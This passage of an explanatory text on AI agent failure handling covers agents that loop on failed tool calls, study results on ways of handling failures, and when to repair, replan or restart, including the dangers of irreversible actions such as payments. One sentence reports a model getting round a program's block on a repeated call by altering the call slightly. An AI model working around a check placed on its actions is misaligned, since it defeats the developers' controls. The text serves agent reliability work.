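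This procedure is an untested sketch, and steps 3 and 4 still depend on a model's judgement. It complements PPA-Plan's warnings, which are meant to prevent such mistakes before the planner has seen any of the text.

### Agents that repeat a failed call

When a tool call fails, most agents add the call and its error message to the context and let the model continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that this record can make them more likely to repeat the call. When the models chose among four calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure.

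To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the tool had recorded the call. About 83% of the effect remained. The models were mostly copying the text of the call, and the error message did little to stop them.

He then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 simulated office tasks with different ways of handling failures:

| What happened after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
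|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error stayed in the context | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A short description replaced the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| The agent deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| The program blocked the exact call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and blocking together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failure was the worst option. The model always chose the most likely next token, so returning it to the same context produced the same call again. Some randomness in the output would reduce this problem. Of the single measures, blocking reduced repetition the most, but it didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one run, the model got round the block by adding pieces of the error message to the same bad call. The instruction was the only change that clearly raised the success rate, although its effect on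 repetition could be due to chance. The test covered only one very small model and 24 tasks, so the results are a good reason to test an agent's error handling but too limited to rank these options reliably.

Larger models also repeat themselves. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated call that returns the same result, whether or not the first call failed. On tasks that need many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it kept its full history and in 57.3% when it regularly summarised that history. The model repeated its latest completed call 48.8% of the time when the researchers removed the record of that call, and 3.3% of the time when the record was present. So an agent should keep a record of what it has done, even if it replaces the exact text of a failed call with a description.

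Blocking repeated calls and returning the earlier result barely changed the success rate, and Qwen3-8B kept proposing old calls. Training worked better against loops. Chen and colleagues trained the model to prefer the action that had later broken a loop over the action that had continued it. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the number of steps fell by about two thirds, but the success rate stayed at about 25%. For this model, loops seem to have been mainly a symptom of being stuck. Qwen3-32B, however, solved 44.8% of tasks after the training, up from 37.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with loops and 12% of runs without them, though harder tasks may cause both loops and failures.

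### Repairing, replanning or restarting

Once an agent detects a problem, it can fix one step, write a new plan from the current state, or start again with a clean context.

| Option | When it makes sense | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one step | The plan is sound and the agent knows which step failed | Redoing that step and every step that used its result |
| Replan from the current state | The remaining plan is wrong but the work so far is sound | Inspecting the state, a planner call and the new steps |
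| Restart with a clean context | The agent can't tell which results are sound | Repeating the whole task |

If the agent names the wrong player for one team in the plan for comparing two Super Bowl quarterbacks, it can fix the mistake by redoing only three of the six steps. If it has the right players but the statistics site is down, it should keep the names and plan another way to find the figures. In the Mara plan, everything depends on the keyword search, so none of it is worth keeping.

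Restarting a task and clearing the context are separate choices. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent makes an error in 3% of steps with a clean context but in 10% when the context is full of failed attempts. These rates are invented. The agent has just repaired an error and has five steps left:

- If it continues in the old context, it succeeds with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.
- If it repeats the whole task in a clean context, it succeeds with probability 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%.
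- If it passes the current state to a clean context and does only the remaining steps, it succeeds with probability 0.97⁵ ≈ 86%, provided the state is correct.

The last option beats a full restart only if the state is more than about 86% likely to be correct. With only two steps left, continuing in the old context succeeds 81% of the time, which is better than restarting.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends always clearing the context before a retry. In his model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later attempt in the same context with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is

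1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

A clean restart restores p₀, so its advantage follows directly from the assumption that p₁ is lower. Yang applies the formula to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, which gives p₁ = 11.3%. He calculated p₁ from those two figures, so the close fit doesn't test the model. The tasks the agent failed at first may simply have been harder. Another agent in the paper started afresh on each attempt but solved only 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, whereas independent attempts would have solved 86.7%.

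Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, compared several kinds of retry on 165 research questions with short answers. An agent based on Qwen3.6-27B answered 38.8% correctly in one run. Three fresh attempts produced at least one correct answer for 49.7%. Adding the model's reflections on its failure to the context reached only about 45%. The best method, at 55.8%, stored the lesson in a small set of extra model weights for the retry. In these tests, the benchmark's reference answers showed when the agent had failed. An agent answering a real user's question often has no such check, and extra attempts then leave it with several answers and no reliable way to choose.

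An irreversible action limits what correcting a plan, replanning or restarting can achieve. Correcting the account number in a plan doesn't bring back a payment that has already gone to the wrong account, and a new plan has to start from a state in which the money is gone. Restarting can make matters worse, because the agent loses its record of the payment and may pay again. Preventing repeated calls is also risky because, as Gumaan warns, an agent that keeps trying new actions can do more damage than one that gets stuck. Developers should therefore put their strictest checks before irreversible steps and store a list of completed external actions where a restart can't delete it.
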